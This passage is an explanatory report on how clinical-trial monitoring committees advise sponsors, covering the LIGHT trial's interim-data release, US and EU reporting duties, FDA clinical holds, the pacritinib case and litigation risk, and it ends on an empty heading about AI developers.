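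The committee released the first-quarter results to Orexigen in November 2013. They were much better than approval required. The hazard ratio was 0.59, which suggested that Contrave cut the risk of these events by 41 per cent. FDA approved the drug in September 2014. By then Orexigen had told the agency that more than 100 people had seen the results. They included the company's chief executive, according to AJMC's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust* (2015). FDA decided that LIGHT could no longer answer the second question and required a new trial, though it encouraged Orexigen to finish LIGHT.

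On 3 March 2015 the monitoring committee reviewed the results at the halfway point. The apparent benefit had reversed in the second quarter of the trial, when more patients had events on Contrave than on placebo. The committee recommended continuing the trial and keeping the data confidential. That same day, Orexigen published the results from the first quarter of the trial in a securities filing about a new patent claiming that Contrave had a positive effect on cardiovascular outcomes.

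| Part of the trial | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter | 43 | 55 | about 1.29 |
| Whole trial, when it ended early | 124 | 119 | 0.95 |

The second-quarter difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that Contrave is dangerous, but it does show how little the first quarter had established. The first-quarter data also contained warning signs. Five patients on Contrave had died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 19 on placebo, and Nissen and colleagues found that nearly all of this gap came from people who had already stopped taking their pills.

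Orexigen defended the release by citing its duties to securities regulators and shareholders. Fleming and colleagues reply that securities rules did not require it. Nissen told TCTMD that he and others had pleaded with the company not to publish (*Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* (2016)). Orexigen's shares rose 32 per cent, to $7.64, on news of the release (BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015)). Sales of Contrave rose too, even though a senior FDA official warned publicly that the benefit was probably false.

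In late March the steering committee voted unanimously to end the trial and publish the halfway results. According to AJMC, Orexigen then spent six weeks rejecting every press release the investigators drafted. On 12 May Orexigen and its partner Takeda announced that they had accepted the recommendation to stop. They said the reason was neither benefit nor harm, and gave no results (BioSpace's *Orexigen Aborts Required Study For Diet Drug Contrave*). About half an hour later the Cleveland Clinic, Nissen's employer, released the halfway figures itself (PharmaLive's *Heart Benefit For Orexigen Drug Nearly Vanishes With New Data*, 2015). AJMC reports that this broke a confidentiality agreement and nobody challenged it. Orexigen said it could not responsibly release data without access to the full set, which it did not have. The day after the announcement Orexigen's shares were at $5.02, below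 their price before the patent news.

It isn't clear that the trial had to end. Darren McGuire, a member of the monitoring committee, told AJMC that patients had not started dropping out faster even three months after the disclosure, and that he thought LIGHT was still producing valuable data. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of FDA, and Bruce Psaty argued in an editorial that the investigators could have published the halfway results to correct the record and then carried on. Nissen answered that patients could now leave to take a drug already on sale, and that doctors would be reluctant to give anyone a placebo after reading about a 41 per cent reduction in risk. Because it stopped early, with 243 of its 378 planned events, the trial could not rule out a 40 per cent increase in risk. Nissen began a replacement, and a further trial by Currax Pharmaceuticals, labelled "NB-CVOT3" (ClinicalTrials.Veeva's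 *Effect of Naltrexone Hydrochloride ER and Bupropion Hydrochloride ER Combination*), started in January 2024. According to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06098079*, it is not due to finish until January 2029, more than 14 years after FDA approved the drug.

Letting executives study the results can be enough to make a trial unacceptable to a regulator, since FDA dismissed LIGHT before the public had seen any numbers. But the number of people who see the results seems to matter a great deal. Nissen told AJMC that about a dozen trials had used the same two-stage design and that, to his knowledge, only LIGHT had failed. A sponsor that showed the results to only a few people could probably examine its committee's reasoning with much less risk to the trial.

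Reputation also restrains some companies more than others. Orexigen published despite lengthy confidentiality agreements, famous investigators and an angry regulator. Sharfstein told TCTMD that companies that expect to deal with the FDA again tend to take a longer view, but that less scrupulous competitors can undercut them.

### What limits the committee

The company that receives the advice also chooses and pays the people who give it. At Novo Nordisk, staff decide what expertise a committee needs and screen candidates for conflicts of interest, and each committee's charter starts from the company's template. The company has occasionally ended a member's contract because of a conflict that arose later. Birck and colleagues call this rare and unfortunate, and nothing suggests that Novo Nordisk has done this to remove a critic. But they say that regulators have not clearly defined what counts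 as a conflict of interest, so the company has to rely on its own judgement. A less careful sponsor could abuse that discretion.

The 2017 panel thought it appropriate for sponsors to recruit and pay committee members, but suggested that committees would be more independent if a trial's academic leaders recruited the members and its data centre paid them. It was more worried about charters and contracts. Some charters limit how often a committee may meet or allow it to review only safety data, and many companies hire members on the same contracts they use for product-development consultants. Such restrictions weaken the committee's main advantage, because a sponsor can more easily dispute advice based on only part of the evidence.

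Committee members can also find it hard to object in public, because they typically sign confidentiality agreements that last well beyond the end of the trial. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets describe a sponsor that finishes a trial and then makes public statements that the committee believes seriously misrepresent the results and could lead doctors to misuse the treatment. Members who spoke out could be sued for breach of contract. If they kept quiet, readers who saw their names in the published paper might assume they agreed with it. The three write that such situations are infrequent but have occurred in both publicly and privately sponsored trials.

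They therefore suggested in 2018 that a mediator might help. The committee and the sponsor would each explain their concerns to an expert both considered impartial, who would then give an opinion on what to tell the public and when. An industry association, the National Academy of Medicine or a professional society could select the mediators. The authors argue that sponsors would have a reason to take part because they want a reputation for good science and ethics.

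Mediation would have suited the six-week argument over LIGHT's press releases, where both sides had reasonable arguments and patients were meanwhile choosing a drug based on misleading figures. It is less clear that Orexigen would have agreed to mediation or followed an opinion it disliked, since the mediator's opinion, like the committee's, would be only advisory. The sponsors most willing to accept mediation are probably those whose committees need it least. The proposal also concerns disputes about disclosure, so a committee could not use it to appeal a sponsor's refusal to stop a trial.

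## What can regulators and ethics boards do when a sponsor refuses?

A monitoring committee has no right to appeal when a sponsor refuses to stop a trial, but FDA or an ethics board can stop it. It is harder for them to find out that the sponsor has refused. US rules require a sponsor to report certain dangers, but don't seem to require it to report rejecting its committee's advice. A sponsor that rejects the advice may also deny that there is any danger to report. To address this, the Dutch ask the sponsor for the advice it rejected.

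Suppose a US company is testing an arthritis drug. The trial's safety committee finds many more heart attacks among patients on the drug than among those on placebo and recommends stopping the trial. The company thinks the difference is due to chance and wants to continue. To give patients an unapproved drug, the company must have an investigational new drug application (IND) in effect with the FDA, and the federal regulations on INDs determine what it must do next.

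### What the company must report

The federal regulation on safety reports, 21 CFR 312.32, requires a sponsor to "promptly investigate all safety information it receives". FDA reads this as covering information from committees, so a sponsor can't ignore a committee's recommendation that rests on a difference in serious events between the trial groups. It must investigate whether those events are reportable.

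The company has to decide whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the heart attacks. The regulation specifically covers events that are common among such patients anyway but occur more often in the treated group, which is the kind of harm that monitoring committees exist to find. If the reaction is serious, and the brochure that tells the trial's doctors about the drug's known risks does not list it, the company must notify FDA and all the doctors running the trial within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. For unexpected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening, it has 7 days from when it first receives the information. FDA can then demand any further data it considers necessary.

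The 15-day limit runs from the company's own determination, so a company that considers the heart attacks a fluke could conclude that it has nothing to report. That conclusion would be hard to defend, because a "reasonable possibility" requires only some evidence of a causal link. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024), in *How to Run DMC?*, a law firm's analysis of the draft guidance, note FDA's view that stopping a trial may require more evidence than reporting a risk. A committee that wants to stop for harm has presumably seen more than enough for a report. The regulation also allows the company to file a report while denying that the drug caused the harm.

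There is a bigger gap when the harm is also the outcome the trial was designed to measure. Sponsors report such outcomes as the trial's protocol describes, and ordinarily don't have to send them to FDA as safety reports. In a trial like MOXCON, which was counting deaths, an excess of deaths might fall under this exemption. The exemption does not apply when evidence suggests that the drug caused a serious and unexpected event; the regulation's example is a death from a severe allergic reaction. FDA could argue that a large difference between the groups is also such evidence, but a reluctant sponsor could dispute that.

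### Reporting the refusal itself

FDA's 2024 draft guidance recommends that sponsors tell the agency about every committee recommendation related to the product's safety, even one to lower the dose because of non-serious side effects. But a sponsor can ignore this request without breaking any rule. Tobolowsky and colleagues point out that FDA made the same request in 2006 and that it goes beyond what the regulations require.

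In late July 2026, FDA still listed the 2024 draft as neither final nor in effect, so the 2006 guidance remained current. Finalising the draft would not change much here, because the request would still be only a recommendation.

The regulations on safety reports, annual reports and the sponsor's general duties don't mention a sponsor's refusal to follow a committee's recommendation. The closest requirement is to send FDA "essential information" that doesn't belong in any other report. FDA could argue that a rejected warning is essential, but the regulation's examples are new technical information, such as toxicology findings, and a report that a study has been discontinued.

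A company that follows its committee's advice has more to report than one that rejects it, since carrying on as before creates no change to submit. A company that stops the trial must tell FDA. If it withdraws the whole IND for safety reasons, it must also inform the trial's doctors and the ethics boards, and explain why. The two MOXCON committees compromised on a lower dose and a rewritten protocol, and US rules require a sponsor to submit such changes to FDA and the ethics boards. The sponsor can make them before getting approval only if participants are in immediate danger.

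The sponsor must still send FDA an annual report listing the participants who died and the causes of death. The report must also briefly describe any known interim results, so a sponsor that had looked at the unblinded data before refusing would have to mention what it saw. But the report is due within 60 days of the IND's anniversary, so it could arrive as late as 14 months after the committee's warning.

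### When the sponsor must stop the trial itself

US law sometimes requires a sponsor to stop a trial. Under eCFR's *§ 312.56 Review of ongoing investigations*, a sponsor that determines that its drug presents "an unreasonable and significant risk" must end the trials concerned as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after determining that they should end. It must also notify FDA, all the ethics boards and every doctor who has ever taken part, and then send FDA a full report of what it did.

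This duty also depends on the sponsor's own judgement. The five days start when the sponsor, not the committee, concludes that the drug is too dangerous, so a delay like MOXCON's 23 days would not in itself break the rule. A company that sincerely disagrees with its committee can continue the trial.

A company that privately agrees with its committee and continues anyway is in a much worse position. If its chief medical officer has written in an email that the committee is right, FDA could argue that the company has made the determination and had a week to act on it. The rule gives managers a reason to be careful about what they conclude, and perhaps about what they write down. An unsure company can ask to discuss the question with FDA, which would also alert FDA to the problem.

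### What FDA can order

FDA can impose a clinical hold whenever it finds that a trial exposes participants, or would expose them, to an unreasonable and significant risk of harm, even if the sponsor disagrees. The test is almost the same as the one for the sponsor's duty to stop, but FDA applies it instead of the sponsor. During a hold on an ongoing trial, no new participants may join and receive the drug. Patients already in the trial should stop taking the drug unless FDA specifically allows them to continue for their own safety.

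FDA can order a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. It normally tries to settle the matter with the sponsor first, but can skip this step when patients face an immediate and serious risk. The sponsor may ask FDA to reconsider, but the trial stays stopped until FDA gives permission to restart.

FDA can also put a trial on hold if the brochure given to the trial's doctors is misleading or materially incomplete. This power would be useful against a company that left its committee's findings out of the brochure, because FDA would not have to prove the drug was dangerous.

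Until FDA issues a hold, it is in much the same position as the committee. Under the regulation, any other comments it makes on a trial are "solely advisory", and the sponsor does not have to reply. Sponsors presumably take those comments seriously because they know FDA can issue a hold.

FDA can also take the more drastic step of terminating the IND, which ends every trial under it. eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination* lists the grounds, which include failing to investigate and report serious unexpected reactions and leaving material information out of a report. FDA usually has to propose the termination, give the sponsor 30 days to respond and offer a hearing if it rejects the response. If there is an immediate and substantial danger to people's health, FDA must terminate the IND at once and offer the hearing afterwards. A company that hides a danger found in one trial could therefore lose its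 other trials of the same drug too.

These powers are much weaker against a sponsor that rejects advice to stop for futility. FDA can put a poorly controlled study on hold if good trials strongly suggest that the drug doesn't work, but this ground doesn't apply to a trial designed to be well controlled. FDA can propose terminating a mid-stage or late-stage trial if there is "convincing evidence" that the drug is ineffective, but a committee's finding that the trial will probably fail may fall well short of that standard. This may partly explain why Argos could reject its committee's advice so openly. FDA could still have intervened if the drug had been harming patients, since even a modest risk is hard to justify for a treatment that doesn't work.

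### The pembrolizumab trials

In 2017 the FDA used clinical holds to go further than a monitoring committee had recommended. The drug company Merck was running two late-stage trials, KEYNOTE-183 and KEYNOTE-185, in patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Both trials compared standard drugs alone with the same drugs plus pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy already approved for other cancers.

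The committee monitoring both trials saw more deaths among patients receiving pembrolizumab. It recommended pausing enrolment while Merck collected more information, and Merck announced the pause on 12 June. Patients already in the trials kept receiving the drug. Three weeks later, the FDA put both trials and part of a smaller one on hold, and patients in the first two had to stop taking the drug.

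FDA published the interim figures at the end of August:

| Trial | Deaths with pembrolizumab | Deaths without it | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEYNOTE-183 | 29 | 21 | 1.61 (0.91 to 2.85) |
| KEYNOTE-185 | 19 | 9 | 2.06 (0.93 to 4.55) |

Neither result is statistically significant on its own, since both intervals include 1. But the two trials pointed in the same direction, and FDA concluded that the risks outweighed any potential benefit. So FDA does not wait for conclusive proof of harm before stopping a trial.

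The case is less informative about refusals, because Merck did what its committee asked and had made the committee's concern public three weeks before the hold. Nobody can tell from this case how or when FDA would have learned of the deaths if Merck had rejected the advice and said nothing.

### Needing FDA's approval later

A company that refuses a safety recommendation and conceals this from FDA will usually have to submit the trial to the agency later, because it cannot sell a new drug in the United States until FDA has reviewed the evidence and found the drug safe and effective.

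A sponsor that rejects a data monitoring committee's recommendation to stop a trial would find it hard to hide the refusal from FDA later. Once the trial is complete, FDA may ask for the committee's meeting records and the electronic data behind each interim analysis. It advises sponsors to archive those data for this purpose. FDA's reviewers could then see when the committee recommended stopping, repeat the committee's analysis and count the patients who died afterwards. A company planning to apply for approval has to consider how the refusal would look to those reviewers.

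The refusal could also weaken the trial as evidence. To support approval, a trial must include adequate measures to minimise bias, and a sponsor that has looked at unblinded data to argue with its committee may have compromised those measures. This can be expensive, as in the LIGHT trial, where FDA required a new study after the early results had spread too widely.

The sponsor may also lose some assurances FDA gave earlier. Before a large late-stage trial, sponsors commonly meet FDA to agree on the design. FDA then presumes that a trial run as agreed is good enough to support approval, "barring a significant scientific development that requires otherwise". A serious warning from the monitoring committee could well be such a development.

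This leverage probably deters large drug companies more than the clinical hold does, because they will need FDA's approval for many other products. This is an inference from their incentives. There is no public record of a sponsor flatly refusing to stop a harmful trial, and so no known case of FDA rejecting a drug for that reason.

A regulator's leverage depends on what the sponsor hopes to gain. A university comparing two old treatments may have nothing to submit for approval. A small company whose only drug is failing may decide that angering the regulator is no worse than going bankrupt. The approval process also comes too late for patients who are harmed while the trial continues, unless the prospect of that review changes the sponsor's mind.

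### What US ethics boards can do

An ethics board can suspend or terminate its approval of a study if the research has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants or if the people running it are not following the board's requirements. The federal rule that grants this power, reproduced in PocketLaw's *§ 56.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, also requires the board to give its reasons and promptly report the suspension to the trial's doctors, their institution and FDA. A parallel rule, eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, gives boards the same authority under the government's general rules for research on people.

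When a board suspends a trial at its hospital, FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting* asks it to identify the drug's application, the protocol and the doctors involved, and to state why it acted. A suspension at one hospital may therefore matter elsewhere, because it could alert FDA to a danger that the sponsor had not reported.

But the board has to know about the danger first, and it normally depends on the same sponsor to tell it. The sponsor sends safety reports to the doctors running the trial, and unanticipated problems are then supposed to reach the ethics board. According to WCG, a commercial research review company, the FDA treats the events in these reports as unanticipated problems. If the sponsor decides that the heart attacks are a fluke and sends no report, the board may not hear about them. It doesn't see unblinded data, so it can't easily discover the pattern itself.

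Where each hospital has its own ethics board, a board can suspend the trial only at its own hospital. The LIGHT trial had 266 centres, so its sponsor could have lost several and carried on. A central board that covers every site has much more power, but then there is no other board to notice what it misses.

Ethics boards could partly solve the information problem themselves. A board can require changes to a study before approving it, so it could require the sponsor to report any recommendation the sponsor decides not to follow. If the sponsor failed to report one, the board could suspend the trial for that alone.

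### The Dutch rule

In the Netherlands, a monitoring committee normally sends its advice only to the sponsor. If the sponsor decides not to follow the advice fully, it must send the advice to the ethics board with a letter explaining why. This rule appears in the *Standaardonderzoeksdossier* (2025), a guide to the documents that researchers must submit for ethical review. The guide comes from CCMO, the national committee on research involving human subjects. The ethics board can also ask to receive every recommendation, but this is not the usual procedure.

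A sponsor that is told to stop and instead lowers the dose has not "fully" followed the advice, so it has to send the advice to the board. The board also reviews the committee's membership and charter before the trial begins, which makes it harder for a sponsor to avoid awkward advice by appointing a weak committee.

STZ (2022), an association of Dutch teaching hospitals, sets out a standard procedure for drastic advice, such as stopping for harm, in trials started by a hospital's own doctors. The committee's advice goes to the lead researcher and their head of department. The hospital's executive board is also informed, and it is ultimately accountable for either following the advice or reporting that the hospital has not followed it. The ethics board and, for some types of study, the regulator or health inspectorate must then be told of the decision, and STZ states that they may still reach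 a different one.

A Dutch sponsor can therefore refuse the committee's advice, but it must send that advice and its reasons for refusing to an ethics board that can stop the trial. The board doesn't have to detect the danger itself or wait for the sponsor to admit there is one. The protocols for PRECISe and the bowel cancer trial both promise to report rejected advice to an ethics board. Both trials were led from the Netherlands, so these promises probably reflect the national practice.

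It is less clear how strictly the rule binds. CCMO describes the guide as an aid to submitting research. The Dutch text says only that the sponsor "sends" the advice, while CCMO's English version says the sponsor "must" send it. Neither version mentions a penalty. There seem to be no published figures on how many of these letters ethics boards receive or how often they overrule the sponsor, so the number of decisions the rule has changed is unknown.

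The rule may also not cover the trials where commercial pressure is greatest. CCMO repeats it for medical device studies, but drug trials now fall under a separate EU regulation. The headings in CCMO's *Notifications*, which covers what sponsors report during those drug trials, include temporary halts, early termination, unexpected events and urgent safety measures, but not rejected advice.

### EU law and the international guideline

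The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, adopted in 2014, is closer to the US rules than to the Dutch ones. A sponsor has 15 days to report an unexpected event that changes the balance of benefit and risk in a trial. If the event is likely to seriously affect that balance, the sponsor and the trial's doctors must take urgent measures to protect participants and report them within seven days. National authorities can suspend a trial, revoke its authorisation or order the sponsor to change it. They normally give the sponsor seven days to comment first, unless they need to act immediately.

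The regulation does not separately require a report when a sponsor rejects its committee's advice. The committee's warning might well count as an unexpected event, or reveal one, but the sponsor initially decides whether it does, as in the United States.

Under ICH's revised international guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), completed in January 2025, sponsors should report urgent safety issues without undue delay to regulators or ethics boards, and to the trial's doctors. The guideline does not specifically call for sponsors to report a refusal to follow a safety recommendation. The Dutch rule is therefore stricter on this point than either the EU regulation or the ICH guideline.

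### Trials outside FDA's control

FDA can impose a clinical hold only on a trial that comes under its rules, so it cannot suspend one that a company runs entirely abroad without an IND. FDA may still have some influence if the company later wants to use the results to sell the drug in the United States, because the agency accepts foreign trials only if they meet standards of good clinical practice, including independent ethical review. Until then, participants depend on the regulators and ethics boards of the countries where they live, and these regulators and boards vary widely in how closely they supervise research.

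Much research inside the United States also falls outside FDA's control because it doesn't test a drug, a device or another FDA-regulated product. A trial comparing two operations or two ways of organising care may have a monitoring committee, but FDA has no IND to suspend. If the government pays for the trial, federal rules on human research generally require an ethics board, and the funding agency can withdraw its money. If a private sponsor pays and no FDA-regulated product is involved, federal law may not require an ethics board, though many universities and hospitals have their own policies requiring one. A private sponsor working outside such an institution could reject its monitoring committee's advice to stop, and no federal body would have the power to suspend the trial.

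## How much does the fear of lawsuits add?

Even where no regulator or ethics board can stop a trial, an injured participant may be able to sue the sponsor. Shareholders may also sue a listed company that hid its committee's warning from them. These risks probably give sponsors some extra reason to follow safety advice, though it is hard to find a decision that the fear of a lawsuit changed. Courts have mostly sided with sponsors that had not seen their interim results. A sponsor that has rejected written advice to stop would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

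### A participant's claim

Suppose a company is testing an arthritis drug, and the trial's committee recommends stopping because of heart attacks. The company refuses in March. A man joins the trial in April, receives the drug and has a heart attack in June. To win a negligence claim in the United States, he must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

To win, he would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care. Eckstein (2019), in *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data*, describes Liu v. Janssen, a Californian case about a 17-year-old who died during a trial of a schizophrenia drug. The appeal court said that sponsors must protect participants from foreseeable harm caused by the study itself, but it overturned the jury's finding of negligence because this duty did not extend to diagnosing or treating the heart condition the boy already had. The man in the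 arthritis trial is complaining about the drug, so he could probably show that the company owed him a duty.

He would also have to show that the company breached that duty by acting unreasonably. The rejected recommendation would help him most here, because it shows that the company knew of the danger in March. But the company could answer that it consulted other experts and had good grounds to think the difference was due to chance.

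Causation is harder to prove, because people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, and the man must show that the drug more likely than not caused his. In CAST, death rates were about 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, which implies that the drugs caused roughly 60 per cent of the deaths among patients taking them. In MOXCON, the rates were about 1.6 times as high, which implies a little under 40 per cent. On those figures alone, a family could show that the drug was probably to blame for a death in CAST but not for one in MOXCON, although both trials stopped for harm. The man can also argue that he would never have taken the drug if the company had stopped in March, but a participant who had a heart attack in February can't attribute it to the company's refusal to stop.

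Finally, he needs an injury to claim for. In Mink v. University of Chicago (1978), women who had unknowingly received a synthetic hormone during pregnancy as part of a trial complained that the university had been slow to warn them of a cancer risk. The court agreed that the university had a continuing duty to notify them, but the claim failed because they had shown no injury caused by the delay.

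The man might also have a claim based on his consent. US rules call for consent forms to promise, where appropriate, that participants will be told about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. Eckstein argues that this promise is often misleading because the people making it normally can't see the findings. A company that has been advised to stop can't use that as an excuse for not telling participants.

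### What happens in court

In July 2018 Eckstein searched two legal databases for US decisions on whether people running a trial had to disclose or act on interim data. Only four of the 21 decisions found came from lawsuits brought by participants or patients, and none of those four concerned a sponsor that had rejected its committee's advice.

The most relevant of the four is White v. Kennedy Krieger Institute (2015), about a blinded trial of a drug for children exposed to lead. Tyron White said the institute's negligence had left him with brain damage. Under the trial's protocol, the institute learned a child's blood lead level only if the level rose above 44 micrograms per decilitre, and then had to act. A jury found for the institute, and a Maryland appeal court upheld the verdict, partly because the institute could not warn parents about results it never received. Advice to stop a trial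 is like a reading above 44, because it gives the sponsor the information. A court could therefore accept the reasoning in White and still find against a sponsor that had ignored its committee.

The participant would first have to obtain the advice. Eckstein cites a 2010 Delaware decision that treated a monitoring board as a medical review committee, whose records the other side in a lawsuit cannot demand. It isn't clear whether other courts would extend this protection to a recommendation in the sponsor's own files. Participants in medical device trials may face another obstacle. A Florida court held in 2015 that a man with an experimental spinal disc could not sue its maker under state law, because FDA had authorised the trial under a federal statute on devices. Eckstein considers it unclear how far this reasoning applies to drugs.

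A committee's advice can also help the defence. In Kinkaid v. Inzucchi (2013), a woman suing the maker of a diabetes drug asked for bladder cancer data from a trial of the drug that was still running at Yale. The judge refused, noting that the trial's monitoring board had seen which patients were on the drug and had reported no concern about bladder cancer. Following a committee's advice may therefore give sponsors some legal protection, which is another reason to comply.

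### Investors' claims

US companies have no general duty to tell shareholders how a trial is going. But once a company talks about the trial, it must include any facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading. Shareholders who sue must show that the missing information was important and that the company acted knowingly or, in some courts, with deliberate recklessness. The Supreme Court has held that a safety problem can be important to investors before it is statistically significant.

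The other 17 decisions Eckstein found came from shareholders' suits. Five of them show what courts have looked for.

| Company | What shareholders said it had hidden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance (2003) | An excess of strokes in a trial, just before a merger | Judge let the claim proceed |
| IntraBiotics (2006) | Dangers of a drug, two months before the trial stopped on its committee's advice | Judge dismissed the claim, since nothing showed when the company had learned of them |
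| Pfizer (2008) | Facts about a heart drug's safety, including an overly strict threshold for stopping its trials | Judge dismissed the claim and accepted the threshold |
| AVEO (2015) | Higher death rates on a cancer drug, which FDA had raised with the company | Judge agreed that the omission was materially misleading |
| NewLink (2018) | Signs that a cancer vaccine was not working | Judge dismissed the claim, since the company had not seen the results |

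What the company knew explains these outcomes better than how dangerous the product was. Alliance had learned by 20 December 2000 that the excess of strokes was statistically significant, and two days later it told the trial's doctors to exclude the patients who seemed most at risk. Shareholders voted on the merger a week after that. In most of the other cases, shareholders could only guess what the company knew and when. A signed recommendation to stop would give them evidence of both.

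A company faces such claims for concealing advice, so it can avoid them by openly rejecting the advice, as Argos did. Universities and private companies have no public shareholders to mislead.

### The pacritinib trials

In the closest real case, shareholders accused CTI BioPharma of hiding its committee's advice. CTI was running two late-stage trials of pacritinib, a drug for the blood cancer myelofibrosis, which scars the bone marrow. Both trials compared pacritinib with the best available treatment and let patients in the comparison group switch to pacritinib after 24 weeks.

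In September 2015, CTI BioPharma (2015) announced that the monitoring committee had advised against letting patients switch treatments, because of safety concerns that were not statistically significant. CTI had consulted outside experts, sent FDA the committee's recommendation and correspondence, and decided to keep to the original plan. CTI openly rejected a safety recommendation, although the committee had advised changing the trials rather than stopping them.

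According to BLB&G's *In re CTI Biopharma Corp. Securities Litigation*, a summary by a law firm on the shareholders' side, the shareholders also alleged that the committee had recommended terminating the trials because of deaths among patients on pacritinib, and that CTI "decided to discharge" the committee instead, supposedly because it doubted the members' impartiality. CTI sold new preferred shares that October and December, and the shareholders said it had disclosed none of this.

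On 9 February 2016, CTI BioPharma (2016) announced that FDA had put pacritinib on full clinical hold. Interim results from the second trial, like those from the first, showed worse survival on the drug. CTI later asked the court to dismiss the shareholders' suit, but in September 2017 it agreed to settle. Mealey's (2017), a legal news service, reported that the $20 million settlement also covered claims against CTI's chief executive, directors and underwriters. A related settlement required CTI to create the post of risk compliance officer and pay for yearly outside audits, according to Faruqi & Faruqi, another law firm for the shareholders.

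The settlement left the allegations untested. If they are true, CTI appears to be the only sponsor publicly known to have refused outright to stop a trial because of harm, and it paid $20 million for hiding the advice to stop. But the money went to investors and their lawyers, not to patients. The suit covered people who bought shares up to the day CTI announced the full hold, so it came after FDA's intervention and did not prompt it.

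Later evidence was more favourable to the drug. Cleveland Clinic's *How a Myelofibrosis Drug Persisted Through an FDA Hold* reports that the second trial's final results showed no significant difference in survival. FDA eventually lifted the hold and in 2022 approved pacritinib for patients with very low platelet counts. The hold had cut the trial short, so these results don't prove the committee wrong. They would also have given CTI little defence against the shareholders, who were complaining about what the company had told them.

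Investors can also win large sums over hidden safety results when no committee's advice is involved. Intercept Pharmaceuticals' shares soared in January 2014 after it announced that a trial of its liver drug had stopped early because the drug worked. The shares fell 18 per cent when NIH, which had run the trial, released data showing abnormal blood fats in patients taking the drug (BioCentury's *NASH companies fall on lipid data*). A judge refused to dismiss the shareholders' suit, and Intercept settled for $55 million in 2016 (Law360's *IN RE: Intercept Pharmaceuticals, Inc. Securities Litigation*).

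### Deterrence

There seems to be no published case of a sponsor following safety advice because it feared a lawsuit. Lawyers can reasonably predict that the fear matters, since a rejected warning would look terrible to a jury and settlements run to tens of millions of dollars. But CTI, if the allegations are true, got rid of its committee even though shareholders had by then been suing over hidden trial results for more than a decade. Pacritinib was CTI's lead product, so CTI, like Argos, may have thought the risk worth taking.

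Private settlements make the effect hard to judge. The family of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who died in a gene therapy trial, accused the researchers of concealing serious reactions in earlier participants and the deaths of monkeys given the same virus. The family settled on confidential terms. Sponsors' lawyers may know of other cases that never reached a judgment, and may base their advice on them.

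### Suing the committee

Committee members have their own legal worries. A participant might argue that they should have stopped the trial sooner, and investors or employees might blame them for stopping the trial of a good drug too soon. *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members* (DeMets, Fleming and colleagues, 2004) warned that neither government nor industry had paid enough attention to the problem.

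Published accounts disagree about whether anyone has sued a monitoring board or its members. Eckstein wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet brought a case against a board. But Fleming and colleagues, citing personal communications, reported in 2017 that several members had been defendants or had to give depositions (sworn testimony before trial) over the previous decade. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012) may explain the discrepancy. Its author knew colleagues who had advised on such cases, all of which had ended in confidential settlements that Eckstein's database search would have missed. *The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)*, a 2009 account of setting up a group of trials, describes suits against members as rare and, as far as its authors knew, never successful. It adds that the possibility of a suit still made it harder to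 recruit good people.

The usual remedy is indemnification, a promise by the sponsor to pay a member's legal costs and any damages. The 2017 panel rejected several terms that companies often propose:

- The member must indemnify the sponsor.
- The member gets protection only by using the sponsor's lawyers.
- The sponsor can withdraw protection for "negligence" without saying who decides what counts as negligent.

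The objection to the sponsor's lawyers is that their main duty is to defend the company, which may want to blame the committee. In 2018, Fleming and colleagues offered a model clause that removes protection only if a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud, because they regard ordinary negligence as too low a bar for removing it. The clause does not cover claims by the sponsor, so it would not help a member whom the sponsor sued for criticising the company in public.

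Many members have weaker protection than this. Sponsors often indemnify only members who ask. Federal law bars NIH from indemnifying people outside the government, though by 2012 several of its institutes were arranging coverage through contractors. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025) found that only one of 13 charters expressly mentioned indemnity from the sponsor, although members' contracts may cover it separately.

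Some members of the 2017 panel thought that full protection might encourage committees to take too many risks. Others replied that universities and companies routinely cover their employees, and that car insurance pays out even when the driver was negligent, without making drivers noticeably more reckless. Most of the panel, including all the paper's authors, concluded that protected committee members could concentrate on patients' safety and the quality of the trial. The panelists mostly work on trials and were giving their opinion, without data on how indemnity changes decisions.

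They are probably right, because fear of being sued doesn't reliably push a committee towards the safer choice. In a large trial of tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer, the drug had roughly halved the number of invasive cancers by March 1997, and the results had passed the boundary for stopping. The board continued for another year to learn more about long-term harms. A woman on placebo who developed cancer that year might have blamed the board for waiting, but if it had stopped and a serious harm had emerged later, other women might have blamed it for stopping too soon.

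### Fear of leaving evidence

The same fear could make committees' advice less useful. If a written warning can later become evidence against the sponsor, a chair may raise a concern by telephone instead, or write "consider stopping" where the members mean "stop". Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Celsion's committee used the softer wording, but the company said this was because the results were uncertain. Members also have a reason to write plainly, since vague advice mostly protects the sponsor and a clear recommendation to stop is the members' best defence if a participant sues them.

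There is better evidence that legal caution affects the documents that govern committees. The 2017 panel complained that charters had become longer and more legalistic, and that rigid procedures could leave a committee legally exposed when something unexpected happens. Eckstein points out that telling participants exactly when a trial would stop creates a related risk, because the promise could be used against a board that had good reason to continue past that point. Lawyers may therefore prefer vague commitments, even though participants would learn more from precise ones.

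Court decisions may also reward sponsors for learning about problems late. NewLink's monitoring plan let the committee recommend stopping if the vaccine was clearly working, but included no check for futility. The trial ran to the end, when median survival was 27.3 months with the vaccine and 30.4 months without it. Nothing shows that NewLink left out the check for legal reasons. But an earlier warning from the committee would have given shareholders the evidence they lacked that the company knew of the problem.

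## Who makes the final decision at AI developers?

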